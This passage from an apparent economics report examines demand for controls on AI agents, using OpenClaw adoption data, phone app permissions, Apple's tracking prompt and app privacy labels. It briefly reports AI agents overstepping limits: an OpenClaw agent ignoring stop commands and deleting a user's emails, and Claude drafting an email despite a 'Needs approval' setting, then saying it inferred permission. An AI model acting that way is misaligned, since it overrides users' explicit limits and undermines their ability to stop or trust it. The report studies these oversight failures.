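Perceived benefits mattered more than perceived risks to whether users wanted to keep using OpenClaw. In Du's statistical model, people who saw more advantage in OpenClaw over other tools had a better attitude toward it, and those with a better attitude were more likely to want to continue. Multiplying the coefficients for these two links gives an effect of about 0.16 (0.32 × 0.49). People who saw more risk distrusted OpenClaw more, and those who distrusted it more were less likely to want to continue, for an effect of about −0.06 (0.28 × −0.22). A difference in perceived advantage therefore went with a difference in intention about two and a half times as large as an equal difference in perceived risk did. The survey probably understates the effect of risk, since people scared off by the warnings never installed OpenClaw and couldn't take part.

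Autonomy was the most common concern in the Reddit posts, at 19.9 percent, just ahead of dependability. Fewer than 3 percent of posts focused on approval steps and other points of human oversight. Users tended to widen the agent's access over time, and one was arranging a phone number and a debit card for it. About 85 percent of the posts about autonomy described that concern as satisfied, compared with only 29 percent of the posts that were mainly about the work of supervising the agent. Ma and colleagues counted posts rather than people, so a few prolific users could have influenced these figures.

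These people may have cared about control even though they adopted OpenClaw, because capability and broad access came together in early 2026. In Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly explains that agents are useful only by "punching holes through every boundary we spent decades building". People who wanted an agent that could do this much could hardly have chosen an equally capable one with better controls. In the earlier invented example, the shopper valued the basic agent at 9 dollars a month and the controllable one at 15. If the basic agent could do so much more that it was worth 20 to her, she would sensibly choose it even with full information, so her choice wouldn't show that she placed no value on control.

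OpenClaw is also popular partly because it is free, according to Information Age, but the AI model behind it usually costs money. One Reddit user was paying for 48 automatic checks a day to see whether anything was scheduled. Of the aspects of the agent that Ma and colleagues distinguished, people were least satisfied with how it used and accounted for resources. The free download is probably a better explanation for why people tried OpenClaw than for why they kept using it.

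The early users were also unusual. Goldman describes OpenClaw as a hobbyist experiment, and 59 percent of Du's respondents had a postgraduate degree. People who enjoy tinkering may accept risks that ordinary consumers would not, and are better at repairing the damage. This explanation fits January better than the following months. In February, "raising the lobster", Chinese slang for running an OpenClaw agent, went viral. By June, *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) described a broad and growing group of users without specialist skills.

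### Owning an agent and supervising it

Many OpenClaw users would have said they had more control than customers of the big AI companies. The software runs on their hardware, stores its memory there and works with whichever model they choose. Fortune (2026) describes this local design as part of Steinberger's challenge to a market dominated by a few large companies. Trend Micro notes that it gives users "a strong sense of security and control". Control was still a selling point on 4 December 2026, when Foroudian's *OpenClaw open-source AI agent platform* recommended OpenClaw for its control over data, memory, workflows and tools.

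Owning an agent in this sense protects people mainly from the company that makes it. An owner decides where the agent runs and what it can be changed to do, and no company can withdraw it or quietly make it favor sponsors. The survey respondents who would pay to avoid sponsored answers suggest that this protection has some value. Supervision is a separate ability to know what the agent is doing and to stop or reverse it, which protects people from the agent's own mistakes.

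The Gmail incident involved both supervision and ownership. Supervision failed when the stop commands had no effect. Ownership let the user end the process on her own computer, but too late to save the emails. Owning the computer also doesn't keep all data on it, because an agent that uses a model on another company's servers sends data to that company. One Reddit user planned to avoid this by running models on their own machine for internal material.

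Some users did spend money to limit the agent. *Agents Unleashed* reports that Mac Mini computers sold out as hobbyists looked for separate machines to run OpenClaw on. They also wanted a computer that could stay on all day, so safety explains only part of this spending. But another user rented a server specifically to keep OpenClaw away from their files. A separate machine is an effective control that never interrupts the user.

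The posts about oversight show a similar preference. People were content with rules they had set beforehand, such as one user's "nothing sends without a human", and with records they could read afterward. They complained when the agent asked again for approval they had already given, or asked on a screen that nobody was watching. Claude Code users made similar complaints.

### Bans, repairs and safer rivals

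Some employers quickly restricted OpenClaw. A Meta executive warned his team that they could be fired for using it on their usual work laptops, according to Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*, which quotes Wired. But bans are hard to enforce. Trend Micro cites a report that OpenClaw was in use at one in five organizations without the IT department's approval.

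In March, China restricted the use of OpenClaw at government agencies, state-owned companies and banks. On 11 March, the industry ministry's vulnerability database published "six dos and six don'ts", which included limiting exposure to the internet and granting only the access a task needs, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026). MLex's *China's OpenClaw frenzy draws security warnings amid nationwide uptake* (2026) describes the official warnings as an attempt to cool the craze. Meanwhile, several local governments were offering support to companies that built on OpenClaw.

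The AI industry rewarded OpenClaw's popularity. In mid-February, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI, and a foundation took over the project. Mark Zuckerberg had also approached him, according to Fortune, even though a Meta executive wanted the software off company laptops. Microsoft's chief executive compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May the company was testing a product based on it. Other developers could reasonably conclude that building an agent with weak controls won't hurt their careers if enough people want it.

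OpenClaw's maintainers did become more careful, though user complaints helped limit how far they went. GitHub reports that tighter restrictions on the agent's workspace brought complaints, while looser ones risked security incidents. The maintainers felt this pressure even though they were giving the software away, so a company that depends on subscriptions would presumably feel it more. Version 2.0, released on 30 August, grew out of an effort to simplify installation and rebuild the browser app, according to TechSpot's *OpenClaw 2.0 lands with an easier setup and a rebuilt browser app* (2026). It was easier for beginners to install but left the sandbox, which isolates risky code, off by default. OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) announced full backups in October, and the project's documentation now has sections on policies, user roles and handling secrets.

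Developers also released rival agents that advertise better security. ZeroClaw has built-in sandboxing and keeps verifiable receipts of the tools it uses, according to OpenAlternative's *ZeroClaw*. OpenAlternative's *IronClaw* describes an agent that keeps passwords and other credentials hidden from the AI model. By autumn 2026, ZeroClaw had about 33,000 GitHub stars and IronClaw about 12,600, together about 12 percent of OpenClaw's total in late August.

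These figures don't show whether demand moved toward safer agents after the incidents. Stars accumulate, so OpenClaw would keep its lead for a long time even if every new user chose a rival. People may also have starred ZeroClaw for reasons other than safety, such as its support for more than 70 model providers. OpenClaw's growth slowed after February, as one would expect of any craze. Monthly counts of active users for each agent would be much more informative, especially if they showed where people went when they left OpenClaw. The Reddit posts suggest that many disappointed users kept OpenClaw but switched to a different model or host, or gave the agent easier work.

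## App permissions on phones

The closest earlier market to the one for AI agents is phone apps, where owners had to decide how much access to give software long before OpenClaw existed. An app needs permission to use a phone's location, contacts or camera, and the operating system blocks access without it. Google's Android originally listed everything an app might use just before installation, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. Apple's iOS let people install the app first and requested permission when the app first tried to use something sensitive. Android moved to similar run-time requests in 2015.

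### A list that few people read

*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users and observed another 25 as they installed apps. In both groups, about 17 percent looked at the permissions during an installation. Of the people observed, 42 percent didn't know the permissions list existed, although it appeared every time they installed an app. Another 42 percent knew about it but didn't look, and some of them said they used to.

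Few people understood the list either. Only 8 of 302 respondents correctly answered three questions about what particular permissions allow. They had to pick every right answer and no wrong one, but some mistakes were basic. The permission to place phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and 32 percent of people thought it let the app charge their credit card, almost as many as the 35 percent who knew it let the app make calls.

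Android's permission list was compulsory, free to read and backed by the operating system, so it removed most of the obstacles to disclosure that buyers of AI agents face. It still failed most users because they didn't notice it. Even among the 42 respondents whom a standard questionnaire classed as most concerned about privacy, only about 40 percent said they had looked at it.

Part of the problem was that the permissions list appeared after the user had picked an app and pressed "Download", when few people want to start comparing again. In *Privacy as Part of the App Decision-Making Process* (2013), Kelley, Cranor and Sadeh tested a short "Privacy Facts" summary that people saw while they were still choosing, with 20 participants in a laboratory and 366 online. The summary led people to choose apps that requested fewer permissions, according to IGERT, a US research training program.

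The few users who read the permission list could also help those who don't. Felt and colleagues found that 22 of the 25 people they observed read user reviews before installing, and six had at some point learned about a permission from a review or news article. If a few careful buyers write reviews, a seller may have to satisfy them even though most customers never check permissions themselves.

### What people would have refused

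A user who objected to one permission on Android's list had to give up the whole app, so installation figures are weak evidence of which permissions people minded. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem by lending 36 people modified Android phones for a week. The phones recorded each time an app used a protected resource and took occasional screenshots. Afterward, the researchers showed participants 423 of these moments and asked whether they would have blocked the app's access.

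Thirty of the 36 participants would have blocked at least one request. Together they would have blocked 149 requests, or 35 percent. In about half of those cases, they saw no connection between the data and the app's purpose. One participant couldn't see why an alarm clock needed their location. People would probably block less than 35 percent in practice, because the participants didn't have to live with the consequences of blocking. In an earlier experiment that Wijesekera and colleagues cite, denying apps data or feeding them false data broke a third of the apps tested.

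Asking users to approve every request would have been impossible. In one study, apps obtained a participant's location, text messages or browsing history about 5,100 times a day, or once every 17 seconds. iOS asked once and remembered the answer, but a user who agrees while looking at a map may not expect the app to keep checking their location overnight. In the same study, three-quarters of all requests came when the user had no visible sign that the app was running. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) proposes a compromise in which the phone learns what a user accepts and asks again only when the circumstances change.

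### Paying with data

The Android list also let economists test whether permissions affected prices and sales. For *When Private Information Settles the Bill*, Kummer and Schulte (2016) collected data on about 300,000 apps in 2012 and 2014. Half of the free apps requested at least one permission that could expose private information, compared with 22 percent of the paid apps.

Free and paid apps differ in many ways, so Kummer and Schulte also compared the free and paid versions of 496 apps whose two versions appeared to do the same things. The free version requested extra sensitive permissions in 191 pairs and the paid version in only one, while the rest showed no difference. Since the paid version worked without the extra permissions, the free one presumably used them to make money.

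Few people bought the more private version. In these pairs, the free apps averaged about 294,000 installations, while the paid ones averaged about 2,900 and cost 1.18 euros on average. That comparison exaggerates how little people cared about privacy, because a few very popular apps can dominate an average and many users probably never considered the paid version. It still suggests that a small charge outweighs a difference in access that most people haven't noticed.

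Apps with sensitive permissions also had fewer installations than similar apps without them, by up to 25 percent in the 2016 version of the paper. *When Private Information Settles the Bill* (2019), the journal version, likewise finds lower demand for such apps at a given price and functionality. The market seems to reward restraint, but users who read the permission list can't account for the whole drop. If only 17 percent of users look at the permissions, installations fall by at most 17 percent even if all of them cancel. Reviews and press coverage may account for the rest, or apps that request many permissions may be worse in ways the data don't capture. The penalty was also weaker for well-known brands than for unknown developers, so a trusted company could request more permissions and lose fewer installations.

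### Apple's tracking prompt

On 26 April 2021, Apple began requiring apps to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. The user sees a standard prompt and chooses "Allow" or "Ask App Not to Track". Unless the user agrees, Apple withholds the advertising identifier, a number that lets companies recognize the same phone in different apps. An app can't ask again after a refusal.

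In *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage*, Kraft, Skiera and Koschella (2023) measured the effect with data from a company that buys mobile advertising. (Koschella runs an advertising technology firm.) They counted ads rather than people, so heavy phone users count for more. The table gives their US figures for two days, one before the prompt and one almost a year after it.

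| Step | 1 April 2021 | 31 March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic from adults, since Apple bars tracking of children | 93% | 93% |
| Of that, users who hadn't refused in the phone's settings | 79% | 54% |
| Of those, users whom the app asked | Not required | 93% |
| Of those, users who agreed | Not required | 36% |
| Traffic that companies could track | 74% | 17% |

The last row is the product of the steps above it, so for 2022 it is 0.93 × 0.54 × 0.93 × 0.36, or about 17 percent.

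Other published opt-in rates are higher. MediaPost's *Privacy Update* gives a rate of 25 percent a year after the launch, based on data from the analytics firm Adjust. IT Brief UK's *Marketers embrace privacy, with 50% of users opting into tracking* reports a worldwide rate of 50 percent for 2025 from AppsFlyer, also an analytics firm. Some of the gap exists because the firms count different groups of people. Some rates include everyone who refused in the phone's settings, while others cover only people who saw the prompt, as AdExchanger's *ATT Opt-In Rates* explains. The higher figures also come from companies whose customers want to hear that tracking will remain viable. But even 50 percent is far below the share of users app makers could track when anyone who hadn't opted out was treated as consenting.

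App makers earn less from ads when users refuse tracking. In the United States, ads to trackable users sold for 51 percent more than ads to untrackable users. Kraft and colleagues calculated that the average ad price fell by 21 percent as the trackable share of users dropped from 74 to 17 percent. They used prices from February 2022 and did not observe app makers' income, so the estimate assumes that the price gap was the same before the tracking prompt was introduced. PPC Land's *Apple ATT shifted 0.07% of apps to paid downloads, four-year study finds* cites larger losses of 25 to 30 percent or more, which developers reported to the UK's competition authority.

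### How app makers responded

Developers mostly stayed in the App Store despite losses of that size. *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues, 2026) compared Apple's store with Google's over the 18 months around the change. Fewer new apps appeared on Apple's store at first, but the number recovered within weeks. Developers used slightly fewer advertising tools and slightly more payment tools, changes the researchers consider economically trivial. The researchers did not observe profits, so some developers may have stayed and earned less.

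Developers also didn't start charging for privacy. For a July 2026 paper, the economist Reinhold Kesler followed more than 580,000 Apple apps, PPC Land reports. The prompt raised the share with an upfront price by 0.07 percentage points and the share with in-app purchases by 0.10 points. App makers who had lost tracking revenue could have sold versions that collect less data, as some Android developers did in 2012, but very few tried it, perhaps because users could now refuse tracking for free.

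Many developers seem to have looked for other data. Among apps that survived until 2025, the share declaring that they collect data linked to a user's identity rose from 10 to 24 percent. Much of that rise may be better reporting, because many more apps had filled in Apple's privacy labels by then. A comparison within 2025 avoids most of this problem. Of the apps in Kesler's original group, 25 percent declared that they collect such data, compared with 37 percent of the others, most of which had entered the market after the prompt was introduced. The increase was mainly in contact details such as names and email addresses, which can help a company recognize a person without Apple's identifier.

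*Goodbye Tracking?* (2022) compared 1,759 UK apps before and after the change. According to a summary by Kraft and colleagues, it found that fewer apps could read the identifier afterward, but many could still collect enough other information about a device to recognize it. Apple's rules forbid this, but enforcing that ban is much harder than blocking access to the identifier.

Developers who limit data sharing lose revenue when enforcement is weak. Kesler and colleagues (2025) compared 852 apps' disclosures about sharing device identifiers for advertising with the apps' actual behavior. About 40 percent violated their disclosures, and those apps earned at least 10 percent more advertising revenue than they would have by complying. Apps complied more often for Apple's users than for Google's. The incentive to violate disclosures resembles Akerlof's problem, because honest developers bear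 a cost that users can't see and competitors avoid.

Enforcement by a platform also has a drawback, since Apple sells its own apps and advertising. France's competition authority fined Apple 150 million euros in March 2025 over the design of the prompt, and Italy's fined it almost 99 million that December, according to PPC Land. In August 2026, Germany's regulator made Apple's promised changes binding and gave it four months to carry them out, according to Subscription Insider's *Apple to Change App Tracking Rules After German Probe*. The complaint in these cases is that the rules burden other developers more than Apple. *Balancing privacy and platform power in the mobile ecosystem* (2026) warns that a platform's privacy rules may help it close off its ecosystem.

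### Why so many people refused

Before 2021, iPhone owners could already refuse tracking with a switch in the settings. Apple enforced that choice, and apps kept working for people who refused. Only 21 percent of adult traffic came from people who had used the switch. Once apps had to ask, 64 percent of the answers were refusals, and the share of traffic from people who had refused in the settings more than doubled. Since enforcement and the consequences of refusing had hardly changed, most of the difference must come from asking people directly and no longer treating silence as consent. If few customers open an agent's control settings, its seller should be careful about concluding that they don't want control.

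Apple's tracking prompt was also unusually simple. It asks about one practice in plain words, whereas the version of Android that Felt and colleagues studied had 134 permissions, with labels such as "Read phone state and identity". Apple's wording probably encouraged refusals, since few people like the sound of being tracked. Wording may even matter more than timing. For ordinary run-time permissions, developers decide when to ask and whether to give a reason. Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues (2021) compared the two in *Explanation Beats Context* and found that giving a reason affected users' decisions more than timing did.

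What users lose by refusing helps explain why phone users and Claude Code users reacted to prompts in opposite ways. Many programmers who tired of approval prompts gave blanket permission. On iPhones, the share of traffic from people who had refused tracking in the settings rose to 46 percent, and Kraft and colleagues suggest that repeated requests annoyed some of them. Both groups chose whatever stopped the questions with the least loss. A programmer who refused everything would have had no working agent, while an iPhone owner lost only some personalized ads. Android's old permission list put users in the same position as the programmers, because refusing meant losing the app.

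The tracking prompt is therefore good evidence that people will use a control when they lose nothing by using it. It is much weaker evidence about whether they will use a control that makes the product worse, such as blocking a shopping agent from the email account that holds their receipts and delivery notices.

### From apps to agents

Phones request permissions either at installation or at the moment of use, and neither design fits agents well. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, point out that a list at installation works only if the developer knows in advance what the software will need, but an agent determines this during the task. Asking at the moment of use suits an app that needs one or two resources. An agent booking a trip may need a name, a birth date, a passport number, a calendar and a card, and a prompt for each would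 defeat the purpose of having an agent.

Wu and colleagues asked 205 people to train an imaginary assistant by deciding which data it could share in a series of everyday tasks. Some requests included data the task didn't need, and participants were warned to watch for this. They shared such data 78 percent of the time when they wrongly believed it was necessary, and about 38 percent of the time even when they had recognized it as unnecessary. Most people can judge whether a flashlight app needs their contacts, but judging what an agent needs is harder when they don't know how it will do the job.

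The researchers then built a model to predict each person's answers, so that an agent wouldn't have to ask every time. It was right 85 percent of the time. If an errand involves ten pieces of data and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is about 20 percent (0.85 to the tenth power). Restricting the model to high-confidence predictions raised its accuracy to 94 percent, which would raise the chance of getting all ten right to just over half. The agent would still have to ask about the remaining decisions.

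Agents on sale also lack the reliable enforcement that phones have. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five of them in May and June 2026. In the Claude chatbot, users can set an action to "Needs approval". With this setting on, Claude created an email draft without asking, and when questioned, it replied that it had inferred permission from the user's request. Short of blocking the tool entirely, the user could not turn this behavior off. Claude Cowork gave no way to withdraw an older session's access to a folder. In ChatGPT's agent mode, the researchers found no way to set permissions for the remote browser at all. (The AI Agent Index had recorded an approval step at checkout, so this may vary by task or have changed.)

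A draft email is harmless, and asking users to confirm something they have just requested would annoy them. But according to the label, a person decides, when sometimes a model does. On a phone, the operating system checks a permission the same way each time, and the app can't influence the result. Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 proposed permission systems for agents, and 12 of them enforce at least some rules without relying on an AI model's judgment. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, as phone owners can in their settings.

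Even perfectly enforced permissions would protect an agent's user less than they would protect a phone's owner. A phone permission covers a fixed resource, such as the camera or the advertising identifier, which the operating system can withhold completely. An agent needs wide access to be useful, and it decides how to use that access. The permission that lets it send messages the user wants also lets it send unwanted ones, and the operating system can't tell them apart. The OpenClaw user might still have lost the emails after granting Gmail access through a flawless permission screen.

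Some agent permissions can be made more like a phone's by limiting the resource itself. A mail connection that can read but not delete would have protected that inbox. For the shopper choosing between two agents, the nearest equivalent is a prepaid card with $50 on it, because the issuer refuses any charge above the balance, whatever the agent tries to buy. Such limits can't ensure that the agent buys the right thing, but they work without a permission prompt, and she can check them before she hands over the card.

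## Privacy labels in app stores and shops

A shopper can check the balance on a prepaid card before she gives it to an agent, but for most other controls she has to rely on what the seller tells her. A standard label can make this information short enough to read and easy to compare. Software already has such a label for privacy. In 2009, Patrick Kelley and colleagues proposed a privacy "nutrition label" for websites, which briefly summarizes in a fixed format what data a company collects and how it uses that data. *Understanding Challenges for Developers to Create Accurate Privacy Nutrition Labels* (Li, Reiman and colleagues, 2022) reports that people in later tests found information faster and understood it more accurately with such labels than with ordinary privacy policies.

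### Paying 59 cents more for privacy

People may understand a label and still buy the cheapest product. *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior* (Tsai, Egelman and colleagues, 2007) tested this with 48 people in Pittsburgh, after screening out the eighth of applicants who saw little or no privacy risk in shopping online. Participants used a shopping search engine and their own credit cards to buy a pack of batteries and a sex toy, each costing about $15, from real shops. Each participant received $45 and kept what they didn't spend, so choosing a more expensive shop cost them money.

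A third of the participants saw ordinary search results. Another third also saw privacy policy ratings beside some of the shops, shown as a row of up to four green boxes. The rest saw the same boxes but believed they rated accessibility for people with impaired vision. The cheapest shop came first in the list and had no rating. A shop with all four boxes charged 3 to 5 percent more for the batteries and 7 to 10 percent more for the toy.

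The table combines the average prices from the 2007 paper with purchase shares from INFORMS's *Online Consumers Willing to Pay Premium for Net Privacy* (2011), which announced the published version.

| | No ratings | Privacy ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Bought batteries from a high-privacy shop | 5.6% | 47.4% |
| Bought the toy from a high-privacy shop | 0% | 33.3% |
| Average price paid for batteries | $14.64 | $15.23 |
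| Average price paid for the toy | $15.26 | $15.88 |

People who thought the boxes rated accessibility paid about as much as those who saw no boxes, so the others were responding to what the rating meant, not just to an attractive symbol.

The premium of about 60 cents, or 4 percent, is a poor measure of what privacy is worth to people, and Tsai and colleagues did not intend it as one. Nobody could show that they would pay $5 more, because the researchers didn't offer that choice. Nine other people refused to buy the toy at all, and they may have cared about privacy more than anyone who stayed. The cheapest shop was also at the top of the list, so some people without ratings may have just clicked the first result, though that can't explain why people with ratings looked further down.

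Participants paid extra based on ratings of privacy policies that the shops had written themselves, in a machine-readable format called P3P. The study did not check whether the shops followed these policies. P3P failed because too few websites adopted it, which Li and colleagues cite as evidence that such schemes need incentives and enforcement.

### Forms that developers fill in themselves

Apple added privacy labels to its App Store in December 2020. Each label sorts an app's data under up to three headings: data used to track the user across other companies' apps and websites, data linked to the user's identity, and data not linked to it. A second screen gives more detail, including purposes such as advertising or making the app work. If the developer declares that an app collects no data, the label reads "Data Not Collected". Google introduced its Data safety section in 2022. It separates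 the data an app collects from the data it shares with other companies, and covers security practices. Users have to expand an entry to see what the data is used for, according to *Exploring the Effectiveness of Google Play Store's Privacy Transparency Channels* (2025).

Developers fill in both Apple's and Google's privacy labels. Apple immediately publishes what they enter, without verifying it. *Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun and Bello, 2026) reports that nobody systematically checks whether Google's labels match what the apps do.

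Apple required labels only for new apps and updates, so developers of existing apps could wait. This makes the rule a useful test of unraveling, the prediction that good sellers will disclose without compulsion. Apps without a label carried a notice that the developer had provided no details, so a developer who collected little data could have stood out by posting one. Only 2.7 percent of apps adopted a label voluntarily in 2021, according to research cited by Alsahdi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Because I didn't touch these and even don't know why I should*. Many of the others were probably abandoned, but Garg and Telang (2022), in *Impact of App Privacy Label Disclosure on Demand*, found that developers who collected more intrusive data timed their updates strategically. Compulsion worked much better, at least at getting developers to post labels. By August 2021, 80 to 90 percent of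 the most popular apps had one, according to Jin (2023), in *The Supply and Demand For Data Privacy*.

### How often the labels are wrong

Even developers who want to be accurate struggle with the form. Li and colleagues watched 12 of them create labels for apps they had worked on, and nine made mistakes. Many misunderstood what Apple means by "linked". If a developer stores the date of a user's last login next to the user's phone number, Apple counts the date as linked to that person. Five of the seven developers who faced this example got it wrong, reasoning that a date alone doesn't identify anyone. Others didn't know what data the ready-made components in their apps, such as analytics tools from other companies, were collecting.

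The form had one good effect that didn't depend on anyone reading the label. A developer in the study replaced Google's analytics tool with a simpler one to make the label easier to complete.

*Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared the privacy labels of 5,102 iPhone apps with the data that each app sent over the internet during automated runs. In 3,281 apps (64 percent), the label left out data that the app was sending. Developers of 347 apps declared that they needed data to make the app work but used it for advertising.

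The researchers looked for apps that handled sensitive data or whose labels disagreed with their privacy policies, so 64 percent is not an estimate for the whole App Store. For the apps they did test, the figure is probably too low. In a trial on 81 apps, the automatic method flagged 49, while people who tested the same apps by hand found problems in 64 apps.

Suppliers of ready-made components are partly to blame for inaccurate privacy labels. Xiao and colleagues examined 18 suppliers' guides to completing the label and found that 14 were wrong, incomplete or vague. One analytics tool collected precise locations from 76 apps, but its guide didn't include location in the data developers should declare.

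Google's labels seem no better. In 2023, the Mozilla Foundation compared the labels of 40 popular Android apps with their privacy policies and found discrepancies in nearly 80 percent. *PrivPRISM* (2026) cites a separate study of nearly 5,000 Android apps, 81 percent of which misrepresented their practices. Across 6,051 apps, Khatun and Bello found that the label and the policy differed on about a third of entries, mainly because the label omitted something in the policy.

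More than 90 percent of those 6,051 apps had at least one mismatch, but the share with inaccurate labels may be lower. An AI model read the policies, and each app had 28 entries to compare. If the model misread 5 percent of entries at random, 76 percent of apps would show a mismatch even if every label were accurate. Some companies also write broad policies that cover data they never collect. A label can also match the policy and still be wrong. In 2,346 of the iPhone apps that Xiao and colleagues tested, the label was consistent with the policy, but both omitted data that the app was sending.

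Labels can also go out of date. Alsahdi and colleagues followed 926,240 iPhone apps over four years and found that less than 6 percent ever changed their label. The unchanged labels weren't necessarily wrong, since some apps may have kept collecting the same data. But when developers did change their labels, the changes did little to bring them closer to the apps' privacy policies. The researchers also contacted 7,000 developers, and many of the 128 who replied valued the label as a way to market their apps as privacy-friendly. Those who replied were probably more conscientious than the rest.

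### Few readers and fewer downloads

*How Usable Are iOS App Privacy Labels?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2022) interviewed 24 iPhone users more than a year after Apple's labels appeared and found that most didn't know the labels existed. People usually opened the App Store already knowing which app they wanted, and many never scrolled down to the label. When shown a label, all 24 were confused by at least one term. Some thought "tracking" meant following their location. Some of the 12 Android users interviewed for *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023) found Google's labels too vague.

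A majority of the iPhone users also believed that Apple had checked the labels, although each label carries a notice that Apple has not. They trusted the App Store and assumed that Apple would not display false information, so a developer who publishes a false label benefits from Apple's reputation.

The labels did affect people who read them. A few of the 24 interviewees deleted apps during the interview or planned to do so afterward. Balash, Ali and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,505 people for *I would not install an app with this label* and found that many entries on Apple's label made people see an app as riskier and less worth installing. These people were reacting to a label that the researchers had shown them.

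Few people seem to read the labels on their own, but the best-known study of the labels' effect on sales found a surprising drop in downloads. In *The Supply and Demand for Data Privacy*, Bian, Ma and Tang (2023) compared the iPhone versions of the 10,000 most downloaded apps of 2020 with their Android versions, which had no label yet. After the label appeared, weekly downloads of the average iPhone app fell by 14 percent relative to the Android version, and revenue from subscriptions and in-app purchases fell by 15 percent. The effect was 2.2 times as large for apps that collected data to track people as for apps that did not. The quarter of apps that collected the least data had no significant drop in downloads.

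If this is right, developers who collect little data gained an advantage over their competitors. But people who read the label probably don't account for the whole drop. Only "a few" of the 24 iPhone users (the researchers' term for up to 15 percent) had read one. If 15 percent of all users read the label, more than nine in ten of those readers would have to reject the average app to reduce downloads by 14 percent. Press coverage may have influenced others.

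Apple's tracking prompt may also have reduced downloads, since it arrived in April 2021, four months before the data ends. The prompt made it harder to aim app advertisements at the iPhone users most likely to install them. That could reduce downloads even if nobody read a label, particularly for apps that rely on tracking. To help separate the two causes, Bian and colleagues use differences in when labels appeared on each app. However, developers had some choice over those dates, and Garg and Telang's finding suggests that they used it. The label's own effect is probably smaller than 14 percent.

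Even a smaller effect gives developers a reason to lie. Suppose an app earns $100,000 a year and an honest label would reduce that by 5 percent. A false label is then worth $5,000. If the chance of getting caught is 2 percent, the penalty has to exceed $250,000 for an honest label to be more profitable. The more buyers rely on a label that nobody checks, the more a developer can earn by falsifying it. Lorrie Cranor, who helped design the 2009 label, accepts in Communications of the ACM that some developers may misrepresent their practices on purpose, but thinks even those who try to be accurate have trouble.

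### The privacy paradox

One explanation for the labels' weak influence is that people care less about privacy than they claim. Researchers call the gap between stated concern and behavior the privacy paradox. In a 2017 paper, the economists Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker described an experiment with MIT undergraduates, who were receiving $100 each in Bitcoin. Offering students a free pizza made them more willing to share their friends' email addresses, whatever they had said about privacy. Small obstacles also mattered, since students tended to choose a digital wallet near the top of the list even if another suited their stated preferences better. Reassuring but irrelevant information about encryption made them less likely to protect themselves from surveillance.

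Similarly, a study of users of the Chinese payment app Alipay found no relationship between how much people said they valued privacy and how often they let other companies' programs use their data, according to ITIF (2021). ITIF is a think tank that uses the result to argue against stricter data rules. The users most concerned about privacy also had higher demand for digital services. Their concern may still be sincere, because someone who uses many such services has more data to worry about.

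On the other side, Bian and colleagues argue that people share too much because companies don't make their data practices clear. Tsai and colleagues' experiment best supports this view. Hardly any of their privacy-conscious shoppers bought from the high-privacy shops without ratings, but many did when a row of green boxes showed each shop's rating. An observer who saw only the purchases made without ratings would have wrongly concluded that these shoppers didn't mean what they said about privacy.

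People can also seem indifferent to privacy labels because they lack alternatives. Bian and colleagues found that labels had smaller effects on popular, established apps, which are presumably harder to replace. Someone whose friends all use one messaging app can't avoid it because of its label without losing touch with them.

The MIT results fit this reply better than they first appear to. A student who picks a wallet from the top of a list may not have compared the options, and one who relaxes after reading about encryption has misunderstood the risk. Lack of information less easily explains why students gave away their friends' addresses for pizza. But much of the loss of privacy fell on those friends, so the result may reflect how little people consider harm to others more than how they value their own privacy.

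Poor information is only part of the explanation. Even with clear ratings, more than half of Tsai's shoppers, all screened for privacy concerns, did not buy their batteries from a high-privacy shop, although the extra cost was under a dollar. Stated concern therefore exaggerates what people will pay for privacy, while behavior in a market with poor labels understates it. *The Demand for Data Privacy* (Bian, Ma and Tang, 2025), a registered experiment, could help show how large each error is. It varies the length of a fictitious app's data policy and the prominence of its key points, then asks people whether they would download the app.

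### What a label on an agent could achieve

The ratings in the shopping experiment had several advantages over app store labels. They appeared beside the price while people were still choosing, they used one simple scale, and another shop sold the same product for slightly more. An agent label would need similar conditions, along with sellers who know the facts and lose more than they gain by misstating them.

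Access is probably the easiest part of an agent to describe. A label could list the accounts the agent can reach, whether it can delete messages or only read them, and the most it can spend. The seller knows these limits if it sets them in software, and a buyer can compare some of them with the permissions the agent requests. A list of data types like Apple's would be less useful, since almost every capable shopping agent would list email, addresses and payment cards. The seller also may not know everything that happens to data it sends to another company's AI model, just as app developers didn't know what their analytics tools collected.

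The label "Asks before every payment" is short enough to put next to a price, and most shoppers would understand it, but it is accurate only if software outside the AI model blocks each payment until the user agrees. A plain description can mislead, as when Claude created an email draft without asking under its "Needs approval" setting. A label can also become wrong when defaults change. Anthropic made automatic review the default in Claude Code in August 2026, so a label from July would have been wrong for many new users. Since so few app developers ever revise their labels, app stores should make sellers reconfirm an agent's label whenever a default changes.

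A label on approvals could steer people toward worse protection. In Anthropic's test, the automatic check stopped far more dangerous commands than people answering prompts did. A label that counted only prompts would favor the weaker safeguard because it is visible. A more useful label would state which actions the agent can't take without approval and which ones an automatic check reviews instead.

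A label could state whether the agent logs every action and how long the user can see the log. Buyers can judge during a trial whether the log is readable, but not whether it is complete. A reviewer could look for gaps by comparing the log with records that the agent's seller doesn't control, such as a card statement or a folder of sent mail. This would catch a missing purchase or message, but not a private file that the agent read and left unchanged.

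Self-declared labels are unsuitable for resistance to prompt injection, because neither the buyer nor an honest but careless seller knows how resistant the agent is. They suit payments much better. If an agent buys something without asking, the customer has a bank record of the charge, and the seller should have a record of any approval. A seller could promise on the label to refund every purchase that the customer didn't approve. A false label would then cost the seller money, so buyers would have more reason to trust it than to trust Apple's or Google's labels.

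## Energy labels on appliances

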